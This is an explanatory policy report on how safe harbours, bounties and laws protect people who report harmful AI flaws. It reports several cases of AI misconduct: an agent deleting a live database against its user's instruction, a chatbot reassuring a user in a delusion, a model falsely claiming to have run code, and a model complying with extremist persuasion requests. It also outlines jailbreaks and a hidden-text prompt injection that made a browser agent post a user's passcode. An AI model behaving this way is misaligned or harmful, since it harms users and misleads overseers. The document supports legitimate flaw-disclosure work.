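# Company safe harbours and bounties for reporting harmful AI flaws, compared with legal rights

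## Why outsiders report AI flaws, and what stands in their way

In AI flaw reporting, people outside an AI company find harmful behaviour in its models and tell someone who can act on it. These people include academics, security researchers, journalists, artists and ordinary customers. A flaw here is behaviour that breaches a stated or implied policy on safety, security or other harm, whether or not anyone is attacking the system. Outside testers often work without the developer's permission, and the developer can close their accounts, leave their reports unread or threaten to sue them.

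Companies have responded with two voluntary measures. A safe harbour is a promise not to punish good-faith testing, which aims to improve safety and takes care to avoid harm. A bounty is a payment for a report that meets the company's conditions. Some legislators prefer to protect testers by statute, which does not depend on the company's consent.

Developers test their own models and invite outside specialists to do the same, but they choose the specialists, and others can rarely reproduce the results. Uninvited testers find flaws that this process misses. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, asked recent models to write persuasive material on subjects such as radicalisation and child sexual abuse. OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models almost never complied, but Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request,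 without needing a jailbreak (an input that gets a model to produce what its safeguards should block).

### Breaking the terms of service

Suppose a customer asks a commercial chatbot for help with a novel and gets back a usable recruitment message for an extremist group. One transcript proves little, because a model's answers vary from run to run. To show that the behaviour is real, she has to repeat the request many times, reword it, and perhaps try once or twice to get round a refusal.

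By then she has probably broken her contract. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid "unsolicited safety testing" and "circumventing our safeguards", alongside weapons development and the promotion of self-harm. The policies do not define unsolicited safety testing, but read literally, the phrase covers her repeated requests even if she never tries a jailbreak. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) also bar individual users from bypassing safety mitigations, and its services agreement does the same for business customers. Older wording, preserved in a copy on WiredWhite's website, made exceptions for some research and for testers OpenAI supported. The current text offers "case-by-case exceptions" to specific partners.

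Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids bypassing the guardrails without the company's prior authorisation, including by "instructing the model to produce harmful outputs". It also gives an email address for reporting harmful outputs. A user may therefore report one she comes across by accident, but deliberately reproducing it to confirm the flaw could break the policy. Safe harbours lift parts of these bans for some testers, on terms that vary by company.

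### Losing the account

The usual penalty is suspension. OpenAI may suspend or close a customer's account if she breaches its terms or if her use could cause risk or harm to OpenAI. She can appeal to the support team, but OpenAI does not refund her payments unless the law requires it. Anthropic may warn a customer, slow her access, suspend it or end it, and it forbids opening another account to get around a ban.

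Companies that monitor for misuse have trouble telling outside researchers from other users. *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025) reports a survey in which 28% of participants had deliberately jailbroken a chatbot. They did it about equally often for entertainment, to explore its boundaries and to get information it had refused them. In the logs, a researcher's repeated attempts look much like those of these users or of someone who wants to use the harmful output.

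Good-faith testers have lost accounts this way. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) report knowing of account suspensions by OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney during public-interest research, with Midjourney suspending the most. They withheld most details to keep the researchers anonymous, but described one case, that of the artist Reid Southen, who is among the paper's 23 authors. Southen had shown with Gary Marcus that Midjourney's image generator had a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney suspended his account repeatedly, without warning or explanation. He lost hundreds of dollars in subscriptions, and blanket bans on credit cards and email addresses made it hard to open new accounts. An academic may also lose access needed for other research, which often runs on the same account.

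### Two American statutes

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US federal law against hacking, forbids accessing a computer without authorisation or exceeding the access one has. Prosecutors can bring charges under it and companies can sue. Our tester has permission to use the chatbot only on the company's terms, and the company could argue that she lost that permission when she broke them. The Supreme Court weakened this argument in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), which held that a person exceeds authorised access by entering parts of a computer that are off limits, not by misusing parts she may enter. *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (2020), a legal paper published before that ruling, calls the Act's application to attacks on machine-learning systems "complex and confusing". It predicts that the Act will deter research on such attacks, as critics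 say it has deterred ordinary security research.

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) forbids bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. US appeal courts disagree on whether the bypassing must have some connection to copyright infringement, which matters a lot to a tester who copies nothing. Courts are also still working out what counts as an access control. In December 2025 a federal judge in New York ruled that a crawler does not bypass one by ignoring robots.txt, a file website owners use to ask automated visitors to keep out (Sookman, 2025, *Ziff Davis v OpenAI key copyright litigation ruling*). Another court accepted that SearchGuard, a system that actively blocks access to content, is an access control under the section (Loeb & Loeb, 2026, *Reddit v. SerpApi LLC*).

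Neither case concerned a chatbot's safeguards, which fit the statute awkwardly. They block the user, as SearchGuard does, but most of what they hold back is text the model has not yet written. The NTIA (2024), a US agency that advises on telecommunications policy, complained that software vendors had used access controls to resist research into flaws in their products. Yet when researchers asked for an exemption covering AI, the Register of Copyrights, Shira Perlmutter, recommended against it in October 2024. She attributed their difficulties to "third-party control of online platforms" rather than to section 1201, according to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*. If she was right, contracts and accounts are a bigger obstacle to researchers than section 1201.

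Anti-fraud laws may also pose a risk to researchers who feed a model false information to probe its guardrails, according to *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025).

AI companies have used these legal theories in court filings. OpenEvidence, which runs a medical AI platform, sued its competitor Pathway Medical in February 2025 under the CFAA, the DMCA and contract law. It alleged that Pathway had used stolen credentials and dozens of prompt injections, which are inputs designed to override a model's instructions. OpenEvidence dropped the case that October, after another company it was suing had bought Pathway, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025). OpenAI responded to the *New York Times*'s copyright suit by alleging that the newspaper's probing of ChatGPT amounted to hacking.

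Our novelist is in a very different position from a commercial rival or a newspaper in litigation. Longpre and colleagues reported suspensions in 2024 but no lawsuit against a good-faith tester of an AI model. They drew their other legal examples from conventional software security, where academics have faced threats and suits. Suspension is therefore a documented risk, while a lawsuit is mostly a possible one, though it may still worry someone without a lawyer. Researchers can also face milder pressure. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) mentions AI researchers whom developers had targeted over their work, including some who were told to redact findings.

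### Sending the report

Suppose she still has her account and decides to go ahead. In software security, the established procedure is coordinated vulnerability disclosure. The finder reports a vulnerability (a weakness that an attacker can exploit) privately to whoever can fix it, waits for an agreed time, usually 90 days, and then publishes. The wait lets engineers repair the system before attackers hear of the problem. The prospect of publication gives the company a reason to act on the report, and publication lets users and other developers learn from it.

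An organisation that wants outsiders to report flaws publishes a disclosure policy, which sets out which systems they may test, what they must not do (look at other people's data, for instance) and where to send their findings. The policy offers no payment. A bounty programme has similar rules but pays for reports that meet its conditions. The flaw must be of a kind the programme covers, and the company judges whether the report qualifies. A company can run both, and can attach a safe harbour to either.

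Even finding out where to report an AI flaw is hard. For *FLARE-AI* (2026), Longpre, Zhu and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems run by developers, security bodies and incident databases, and consulted 49 experts. Many of the AI researchers they spoke to did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels, or could not tell which channel suited which flaw. Three of the 12 systems allowed anonymous reports and nine allowed public disclosure. OpenAI's form on the bounty platform Bugcrowd had seven fields, while the form at MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, had 53.

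If our tester's request works on several companies' chatbots, as jailbreaks often do, she has to fill in each company's form herself. The FLARE-AI survey found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors. She cannot safely send anyone sexual images of children that a model has produced, because even possessing them can be a crime, and few of the reporting systems offer guidance on this. Faced with these obstacles, many people post their jailbreaks on social media.

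### The 2024 safe harbour proposal

On 5 March 2024, Longpre and 22 co-authors from universities, a law school and several nonprofits published the paper that drew attention to safe harbours for AI testing. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an accompanying open letter, according to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025).

The paper compared the policies of seven companies: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. All had rules on acceptable use. Only OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney showed any sign of an appeals process for penalised users, and only Google and Inflection gave users some justification when they enforced their rules. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had safe harbours, but these dated from conventional security work and covered problems such as unauthorised access to accounts. Meta and Anthropic also reserved "final and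 sole discretion" over whether a tester had acted in good faith. Cohere permitted adversarial testing if testers reported the harmful outputs, but made no explicit legal promise. OpenAI widened its safe harbour to include "academic model safety research" after reading a draft of the paper, but none of the companies gave comprehensive protection.

Longpre and colleagues asked companies for two commitments. Under one of these, a *legal safe harbour*, the company would bring no claim under the DMCA, treat the research as authorised under the CFAA and waive any contrary terms of service. If somebody else sued the tester, the company would make it known that she had acted in good faith. In return, she would follow the disclosure policy by testing only the permitted systems, respecting privacy, reporting promptly and withholding details for the agreed period. She would have to be able to justify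 her conduct afterwards, and the company would not be the sole judge of it.

That promise would still leave the company free to close her account, so the paper also proposed a *technical safe harbour*, a commitment to make all reasonable efforts not to penalise the accounts of good-faith testers. Without it, the paper argued, the rules deter honest people from studying weaknesses that malicious users go on exploiting. Companies would need a way to tell the two groups apart, and the paper suggested two. Universities or other trusted third parties could vet researchers in advance, with each institution responsible for misuse under its own access keys. Or researchers could register their plans beforehand, so that a company could check a flagged account against the register and an independent reviewer could hear appeals.

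The proposal called for voluntary commitments and acknowledged their limits. A company can waive its own civil claims, but it cannot promise that a prosecutor will not bring charges. The Justice Department had announced in 2022 that "good-faith security research should not be charged", but this is a policy, and the proposal suggested that guaranteed protection against criminal liability might need a statute.

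Their account of deterred and frustrated researchers came from informal discussions among themselves and their colleagues, which they acknowledged were "an imperfect sample". The sample left out people who had decided against safety research, lacked access or feared liability, so it missed those the rules deterred most. The evidence also came from advocates of a remedy, and nobody outside the group can check suspensions whose details remain private.

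The pattern of testing is easier to weigh than the testimony. Most of the testing the paper's authors knew of involved either OpenAI's models, where they found enforcement "often lax", or Meta's Llama, which researchers can download and run on their own machines with no account to lose. Fear of suspension would explain this pattern, but researchers may also have chosen Llama because downloading a model gives them deeper access to it, and OpenAI's models because most people used them.

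### The argument for company arrangements

A company could reply that legislation is unnecessary because promising not to punish testers, and also paying them, would bring in at least as many useful reports as a legal right to test. That conclusion rests on five premises, which later sections examine.

1. Legal and account risk keeps flaws unreported.
2. A company's promise removes that risk as well as a statute would.
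3. Payment draws effort that a bare right would not.
4. Companies accept reports of the flaws that matter to the public.
5. Reports made on company terms reach those who can fix the flaw and those who need to know about it.

The 2024 evidence supports premise 1 but doesn't show how many reports go missing. They may instead go missing because people don't know where to send them, in which case neither a promise nor a statute would change much. Premise 2 looks doubtful wherever the company alone decides who acted in good faith, and it fails for criminal charges, which the company cannot waive. Statutes also have gaps, since one that bars lawsuits may still let a company close accounts.

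The main advantage of company schemes is that they can pay testers. A legal right to test doesn't pay testers for their time, and software companies have been buying flaw reports long enough to provide evidence of what payment does. Premises 4 and 5 concern what happens once a report exists. At that stage, a right to test is no better than a company's promise, because it doesn't oblige anyone to read the report. If companies reject reports of the flaws that matter, or keep the reports to themselves, the remedy would have to be a duty on the companies.

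## Which AI failures count as reportable flaws

A tester has to show that her finding is of a kind the recipient accepts, and security teams mostly accept vulnerabilities. AI researchers have found the term "vulnerability" too narrow and proposed "flaw" instead, but they disagree about what counts as a flaw. The definition matters because a safe harbour, bounty or statute helps a tester only with the failures it covers.

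### Four overlapping terms

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme gives each publicly known software vulnerability an identifier, so that vendors and defenders can refer to the same one. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August, define a vulnerability in two parts. The first is a weakness in a product that someone can exploit, with damage to confidentiality (secrets leak), integrity (data or behaviour is corrupted) or availability (the system stops working for people entitled to use it). The second part covers conditions or behaviours that allow a breach of "an explicit or implicit security policy", and doesn't mention exploitation. This second part follows a definition from the CERT Coordination Center, a body at Carnegie Mellon University that helps finders and vendors handle disclosure. *On managing vulnerabilities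 in AI/ML systems* (2021) also adopted that definition.

FLARE-AI, by Longpre and colleagues, keeps the structure of that second half but widens the policy. It defines a flaw as a set of conditions or behaviours that allow the violation of an explicit or implicit policy on "safety, security, or other undesirable effects" of using an AI system. The definition includes flaws that have not yet hurt anyone.

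The other two terms concern harm. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, give the definitions of the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation. An AI incident is an event, or a series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to one of four kinds of harm:

- injury or damage to people's health
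- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or of laws protecting fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

An AI hazard is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident. Longpre and colleagues define a hazard more simply, as conditions that may lead to an incident, and define a vulnerability the same way. They distinguish the two terms by who uses them, with safety engineers saying "hazard" and security specialists saying "vulnerability" when they deal with threats to software.

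A single failure can therefore fall under several of these terms. For example, a recruitment tool might score applicants lower if they have certain names, in breach of its developer's policy against discrimination. The tool has a flaw from the start and is also a hazard, and an incident occurs once an employer uses it to reject people unlawfully. Few security teams would call it a vulnerability, because nobody is exploiting anything. Incidents can also happen without a flaw, as when a fraudster uses a translation model that works as it should.

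The line between hazards and incidents is still disputed. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts near misses as incidents and reports that no consensus definition had emerged by July 2025. If an agent deletes a folder that its user happens to have backed up, the OECD would probably call that a hazard, but it would be an incident under the 2025 paper's definition.

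### Intent or policy

*Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024), published two years before FLARE-AI, defined a flaw as unexpected model behaviour that falls outside the model's "defined intent and scope". Intent is the model's stated purpose, including its expected users and performance, and scope is the limits of its intended operation, including known weaknesses. The developer sets out both in a model card, a document published with the model. For example, the developer of an image generator might promise pictures free of demographic bias, and the developer of a malware detector might promise no more than one false alarm per thousand harmless files. Testers can then measure the model against these promises.

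The problem with this definition is that the developer writes the promise, so a developer that promises very little has very few flaws. Cattell and colleagues would also let it use the scope section to exclude known problems that it can't or won't fix in the coming year. They found that cards varied a lot. Meta's card for Llama 2 was extensive, while Mistral's card for a base model, which other companies were meant to build on, was too sparse for Cattell and colleagues' process.

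At the DEF CON hacking conference in August 2024, 495 participants filed 200 flaw reports over two days on OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) reports that the organisers had to write a new model card first, because "without affirmatively stating design intent, there is no way to show violation". The organisers deliberately made the card's claims unachievable so that participants would have plenty to disprove. One participant, a policy researcher, showed that OLMo readily gave legal advice, some of it wrong or invented. The panel accepted the point and changed the card to say that OLMo was not for legal advice.

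McGregor and colleagues argue that this change makes responsible users much less likely to repeat the harm. That seems plausible for a company building a product on OLMo, whose engineers may well read the model card, but less plausible for someone who asks a chatbot about her lease and has never heard of model cards.

Cattell and colleagues anticipated part of this problem by proposing a "common use" clause, which would bring a use into scope once enough people had adopted it, whatever the developer intended. Legal advice might well qualify. But they did not specify how many people would be enough, and someone other than the developer would have to apply the clause.

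The policy-based definition in FLARE-AI lets a tester rely on expectations nobody has written down. For example, she can argue that an agent should keep files its user told it to keep, even without a model card. This matters because many companies have written little down. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors and found that only 18% explicitly addressed AI security. Another 44% had some way to report vulnerabilities but didn't mention AI.

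Implicit policies are harder to prove than explicit ones because the developer may deny that they exist. The definition also doesn't specify whether the policies that count are those of the developer, the business using the model, the law or the public.

Both definitions work poorly when the policy itself is the problem. If a companion app's published guidelines require its model always to affirm what users believe, a model that encourages a delusion is doing what its developer intended, so it has no flaw under the 2024 definition. Under the FLARE-AI definition, a tester would have to appeal to an implicit policy that contradicts the explicit one. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that defining a reportable flaw "involves normative choices about acceptable AI behavior". The OECD's definition of a hazard avoids this problem because it requires plausible harm but not a breach of policy. FLARE-AI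 also accepts reports of hazards, so a tester could file one even if the developer insisted that nothing was wrong.

On balance, the policy-based definition suits outside testers better, because the developer can't narrow it just by editing a document. The intent-based definition is easier to apply where a developer has made specific promises, and testers should cite any promise the developer has broken.

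### Five assumptions behind exploit-based rules

Disclosure rules for software developed around failures in which someone attacks, the attack crosses a security boundary, the finder can reproduce it, it affects an identifiable product, and an engineer can patch the flaw. The chipmaker NVIDIA defends this approach in *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models*, which argues that "CVEs exist to track discrete, fixable weaknesses". AI failures often lack one or more of these five features.

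The first assumption is that someone is attacking the system. OpenAI (2025) assigns CVE identifiers to vulnerabilities in its own products only if they are exploitable. It excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations and policy bypasses, and asks people to report them through other channels. Yet ordinary use can do serious damage. McGregor and colleagues point to two cases in which lawyers filed court papers citing case law that a chatbot had invented, which harmed the lawyers, their clients and the courts without any attack.

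A conventional exploit also crosses a boundary that the system was supposed to enforce. In SQL injection, for example, an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which stop the database from treating the input as a command. Language models have no equivalent safeguard, according to *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). A model predicts the next token (a word or part of one) from all the text before it, and nothing inherent in that process separates instructions from data. The NCSC therefore thinks prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the way SQL injection is.

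The CVE Program tells its members not to count bypassing "inherently imperfect" detection techniques as a vulnerability, unless the technique is fundamentally ineffective or badly implemented. Under that rule, most chatbot jailbreaks would probably not count, even though a chatbot's safeguards resemble a security boundary. Other failures don't involve crossing a boundary at all, such as when a chatbot gives dangerous advice to someone who sincerely asked for help.

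Reporters often need to show that a failure is repeatable, because people expect models to make some mistakes. Cattell and colleagues use the example of a spam filter. A report that it missed one email is of almost no use to the vendor, and even thousands of missed emails may require little more than new training data. A report describing an easy way to get past the filter is far more useful. At DEF CON, the panel most often rejected reports because they demonstrated a single instance of a known type of failure without showing that it was systematic. Testers of commercial models also often can't see which version they are using, and they can't reproduce the original behaviour once the company changes it.

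The fourth assumption is that a flaw belongs to a particular product. A CVE record must name at least one product, and products that are vulnerable because they share code get the same identifier. But Bieringer, Mc Gregor and colleagues (2024) argue in *Position* that most attacks on AI are independent of the model. An evasion attack, which alters an input to change the output, may work against almost any system that takes inputs, even if the systems share no code. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) likewise warns that failures may transfer between models, and recommends coordination centres to pass on reports. NVIDIA draws a different conclusion, arguing that an identifier for one model would only restate a weakness that all models have.

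Whether a behaviour matters also depends on the product. Bieringer and colleagues give the example of a vision system that confuses red and green, which is dangerous in a self-driving car but trivial at a supermarket checkout that sorts apples. Someone testing a general-purpose model may not know which products use it.

Finally, exploit-based rules are designed around flaws that can be patched. The US standards agency NIST publishes an older CVE definition under which fixing a vulnerability "typically involves coding changes". Under the current CVE rules, members should assign identifiers whether or not a fix exists, but vulnerabilities are still separated partly by whether each can be fixed on its own. Fixing a model may mean retraining it, changing its architecture or abandoning one of its uses, and the problem can return in a later version.

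If engineers can't fix the system, the usual 90-day wait in coordinated disclosure mainly delays the warning to users. Bieringer and colleagues suggest that organisations collect harmful inputs and share them in batches, which would give developers time to take other measures, such as restricting access.

Under the CVE rules, members may not refuse an identifier solely because the technology is AI, and they should assign one if they can't decide after a reasonable effort. According to minutes of the CVE Board, the programme's AI working group has drafted guidance covering prompt injection, and holds that most issues arise in applications of models. NVIDIA takes the same view. This is sensible for security problems, because a company can limit what an application does even if it can't repair the model inside. But NVIDIA also counts bias among the "statistical behaviors" that developers should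 handle in application design and that fall outside the CVE definition. Under that reading, someone who finds a biased model would have to report it somewhere else.

### Five test cases

Five kinds of failure show where these assumptions hold. Most have a documented example from 2025 or 2026.

**(a) Hidden text on a web page makes an agent leak a user's mail.** An agent is a model that can act through tools such as a browser or an email account. A user asks it to summarise a page that contains hidden instructions to copy something from her mailbox. In August 2025 the browser company Brave published a demonstration of this attack on Comet, Perplexity's browser with an AI assistant. Instructions hidden in a Reddit comment made the assistant fetch a one-time passcode from the user's Gmail and post it publicly.

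**(b) An agent deletes a user's data with no attacker present.** In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin reported that Replit's coding agent had deleted a live database, although he had told it to make no changes. The agent had the technical access to do this.

**(c) A chatbot reinforces a user's delusion over weeks.** Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter, talked to ChatGPT for about three weeks in May 2025 and came to believe he had discovered a world-changing mathematical theory. He repeatedly asked whether the theory was real, and the chatbot reassured him, the *New York Times* reported that August.

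**(d) A model ranks CVs differently by name.** Two applicants submit identical CVs under different names, and the model consistently ranks one higher. The nearest documented example is an outside audit for gender and racial bias in how LinkedIn's Talent Search ranks candidates, published in 2026 and cited by Longpre and colleagues.

**(e) A model misreports what it did to finish a task.** In April 2025 the research group Transluce found that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 model often claimed to have run code when it could not run any. Such a false claim may be a simple error or a sign of misalignment, in which a model pursues aims or uses means that its developer and users did not intend. A tester can show that the claim is false without knowing its cause.

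| Case | Attacker? | Boundary crossed? | Repeatable? | One product? | Discrete patch? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Leaked mail | Yes | Partly: private mail gets out, but the model has no firm line between data and instructions | Often, though perhaps not on every run | No: other agents share the weakness | Partly: the company can limit the agent's access |
| (b) Deleted data | No | Unclear: the agent disobeys the user but has the access | Difficult: it may depend on a long session | Partly: it depends on the model and the tools around it | Partly: backups and tighter permissions limit the damage |
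| (c) Reinforced delusion | No | No | Difficult: it develops over weeks with one person | Uncertain: other chatbots may behave similarly | No |
| (d) Biased ranking | No | No security boundary, though possibly a legal one | Yes, but only across many CVs | No: many recruitment tools may use the model | No: retrain the model or stop using it this way |
| (e) False account of work | No | No | As a rate over many tasks | Uncertain: other models may do it too | No: checks can catch some false accounts |

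Case (a) fits best because it involves an attacker and a leak of private data. A security team can recognise it as a vulnerability even though no complete fix exists. Case (b) is the most borderline. Deleting a database damages integrity and availability, and if the user's instruction counts as a security policy, the second half of the CVE definition could cover it. But OpenAI's requirement that a vulnerability be exploitable would probably rule it out.

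Case (c) does not clearly meet any of the assumptions, yet it may involve the most serious harm to a person. Case (d) is repeatable, but the tester needs a large and fair sample of CVs, and the company can argue that hers is skewed. Cattell and colleagues would also accept a hiring model's errors if their rate was within industry standards. In case (e), a single false account could be an ordinary mistake, so the tester again has to show a pattern.

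All five can count as flaws under the policy-based definition, at least if one accepts implicit policies against deleting data, reinforcing delusions and giving false accounts of work. Whether they count under the intent-based definition depends on what each developer has promised.

### Does this make every bad answer reportable?

One objection is that such a broad definition lets anyone report anything. Chatbots often make mistakes, and almost every one arguably breaches some implicit policy on accuracy or harm. Bieringer and colleagues raise a related worry about security reports. Handling one properly can involve engineers, lawyers and communications staff, which is reasonable for rare software vulnerabilities but may be impossible if every harmful query could produce an incident.

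Longpre and colleagues reply that a reporting system should accept reports broadly and sort them afterwards. FLARE-AI accepts all flaws, hazards, vulnerabilities and incidents, and its first questions establish whether harm has already happened and whether someone with bad intent could use the flaw. A rule that admits only exploits would exclude (c) and (d) before anyone had judged their seriousness. With broad intake, staff can still set aside a trivial wrong answer during triage, when they check and grade reports.

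Cattell and colleagues offer a useful basis for deciding which AI failures count as reportable flaws. Some failures are so bad that a single instance deserves attention, such as an agent destroying a company's database. Others, such as a slightly lower score for one CV, matter only if they add up to a pattern.

The DEF CON trial suggests that sorting reports is feasible but laborious. McGregor and colleagues compare judging each of the 200 reports to a small peer review. To manage the work, the panel made quick checks first, returning most reports to their submitters, and called on specialists for subjects such as law. The trial covered one model over two days, with the reviewers in the same room as the participants. A company with hundreds of millions of users would receive far more reports on far more subjects.

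Accepting a broader range of reports also gives more power to whoever triages them. Testers can read a narrow published rule before they start, and critics can object to it, but testers learn of a triage decision only after doing the work and may never learn the reasons. Reports that FLARE-AI passes to the CERT Coordination Center go to experts outside the AI companies, who arrange disclosure "if warranted", according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU researchers help close a critical security gap across AI platforms*. Cattell and colleagues go further and propose an independent panel to hear appeals, because a vendor should not have the only say over whether a flaw exists. Without a check like this, a company could accept every kind of report and still act only on exploits.

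## What a company's safe harbour promises

HackerOne runs a platform where companies publish disclosure policies, receive flaw reports and pay bounties. Since 2022 it has offered its customers the Gold Standard Safe Harbor, a standard legal safe harbour for ordinary security research. In January 2026 it announced another for AI testing (HackerOne, 2026), which follows much of the legal half of Longpre and colleagues' 2024 proposal. Companies can adopt either text or both. Premise 2 is that a company's promise removes legal and account risk as effectively as a statute would. The AI text is a good test of this premise because it covers more kinds of flaw than large AI developers' own promises do.

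### The statement clause by clause

A company that adopts HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* first declares that it considers good-faith AI research "authorized activity". This addresses the CFAA, because a company that authorised testing in advance can hardly argue in court that the tester accessed its systems without authorisation.

The company then exempts the research, "on a limited basis", from any terms of service or acceptable-use rules that would interfere with it. Without this exemption, the company could authorise a test and still sue for breach of contract. A customer who repeats a prompt to confirm that a chatbot writes recruitment messages for extremists would no longer break her contract, but the exemption would not cover selling the prompt to a recruiter.

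The adopter also promises not to sue the tester or report her for the research, even if she bypassed technical measures that protect the system. The mention of technical measures addresses section 1201 of the DMCA. The clause doesn't specify who would receive a report. It most obviously refers to the police, though she could argue that it also rules out a complaint to her employer or university.

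If someone else sues a researcher, the company will "take steps to make known" that she acted in good faith. She has to ask for this, and the company need only act on the information it has. A letter to the court would probably be enough. The company doesn't promise to pay for her lawyer, which may be what she needs most. Google has separately given seed funding to a legal defence fund for good-faith security researchers, as its *Escaping the Doom Loop* describes.

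These promises depend on the definition of good faith. The tester must be investigating "a potential flaw, vulnerability, or unintended outcome" in an AI system. She must design the work to avoid harming individuals or the public, and use what she learns primarily to promote the security or safety of the system or its users. The AI version is much broader than HackerOne's *Gold Standard Safe Harbor Statement*, which covers only a "security flaw or vulnerability". Dangerous advice from a chatbot is at least an unintended outcome, even if nobody attacked the system.

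The AI version is narrower in one respect. The Gold Standard allows findings to serve the whole class of devices or services to which the tested computer belongs, while the AI version mentions only the tested system and its users. Someone who tests one company's chatbot mainly to warn users of another company's therefore has a weaker claim to protection.

The statement gives examples of conduct that may fall outside good faith:

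- withholding findings until the company pays
- damaging systems unnecessarily or copying out sensitive data
- reverse-engineering or duplicating a system to build a competing product

The safe harbour applies only to systems that the adopter owns or controls. Many AI products combine one company's application with another company's model, and it is unclear who "controls" the result. A retailer that builds a shopping assistant on OpenAI's model controls the instructions and tools but not the model itself. If a tester jailbreaks the assistant, the retailer can promise not to act against her, but it can't make that promise on OpenAI's behalf.

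Finally, the waiver, the promise not to sue and the offer of help cover only research that the tester reports "while this program is active". Read literally, this leaves out someone who tests for a week and finds nothing to report, and someone who finds a serious flaw just before the company closes its programme. pwnkit's *HackerOne Program Audit* (2026), by the maker of an automated testing tool, found that 135 of the 590 HackerOne programmes visible to a researcher's account in May 2026 had paused submissions. The opening declaration of authorisation has no such condition, so a tester in either position could still rely on it.

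### Accounts, publication and the judge of good faith

Adopters do not expressly promise to leave a tester's account open, although that promise was the technical half of the 2024 proposal. A tester could argue that the waiver protects her anyway, because a company can't fairly suspend her for breaking terms it has waived. But companies reserve other grounds for suspension, such as risk to themselves, and closing an account isn't legal action. The argument also helps little when an automated system closes her account first and leaves her to appeal.

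A company's safe harbour statement doesn't give researchers a right to publish their findings, but it doesn't require secrecy either. Whether they can publish depends on the programme's other rules, which often require the company's permission.

The statement also does not specify who decides whether a tester acted in good faith. HackerOne's guidance for customers says this "should not be unilaterally determined by an organization". It advises the company and tester to try to agree and, if they can't, to look to best practices and standards. It also says that protection, once it applies, "may not be removed retroactively".

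Neither rule appears in the statement. The guidance describes what a "leading-edge" safe harbour should contain, and its disclaimer makes each organisation "wholly responsible" for its own programme guidelines, so adopting the statement doesn't clearly bind a company to either rule. A tester might still persuade a court to take the guidance into account, since an adopter's page carries a badge linking to HackerOne's guidelines and she could have relied on them. Once a company has switched the option on, HackerOne locks it and the company has to ask its HackerOne representative to remove it, which prevents a hasty withdrawal but still lets a determined company withdraw.

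The tester is better off with no named judge than with the company as judge, because a court would have to apply the definition itself. Without going to court, she could ask HackerOne to mediate. But according to *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty* (2023), platforms generally can't override a company's final assessment of a report. Four of the bug hunters interviewed thought mediation was biased towards the companies that pay the platforms, and two said they might not report a potential bug, to avoid an argument over scope.

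### Why the promise has legal force

Hacking statutes mostly punish access without permission, and the system's owner is usually the one who can give it. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* concludes that the target's consent can remove most of the risk under fraud law and the CFAA, and mentions bounties as one way to get it. Mozilla (2018), the maker of Firefox, was early to use this approach. It promised not to sue participants in its bounty programme under any law, and separately stated that it considered their research "authorized" under the CFAA.

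A safe harbour protects testers more if the company states that it authorises their testing, as well as promising not to sue. The promise restrains only the company, whereas authorisation affects whether the tester committed an offence at all. A company can't waive criminal charges, but its public authorisation can give the tester some protection against them, because a prosecutor alleging unauthorised access would have to explain why the owner had authorised it.

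If the company broke its word and sued her, she could argue that the safe harbour was a contract, because the company offered not to sue anyone who tested and reported under its rules, she accepted by doing so, and the company got her report in return. If the court found no contract, American law might still protect her through promissory estoppel. This doctrine lets a court enforce a promise if the person who made it should have expected others to act on it, someone did, and that person would otherwise suffer an injustice. She would probably have to show that she knew about the safe harbour before she started testing.

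Both defences become much weaker if the company has kept "sole discretion" over who acted in good faith, because it can then decide that its promise doesn't apply. American courts do often require companies to use such discretion honestly. A researcher using either defence also has to hire a lawyer after the dispute has begun. *The Legal Risks That Chill Good-Faith Security Research* (Pisaniello, Park and Thomas, 2026) reports that legal threats disrupt researchers' work and cost them money even when the legal basis is questionable and the threats are never carried out.

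### Whom it cannot bind

The company's promise doesn't bind prosecutors, who can pursue other offences. For example, an AI company's permission doesn't make it lawful to possess sexual images of children that its model produced. The Justice Department's 2022 policy against charging good-faith security researchers gives some reassurance, but CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* quotes HackerOne's chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, as saying that it "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". The policy concerns security flaws, which a test for bias or bad medical advice may not look for.

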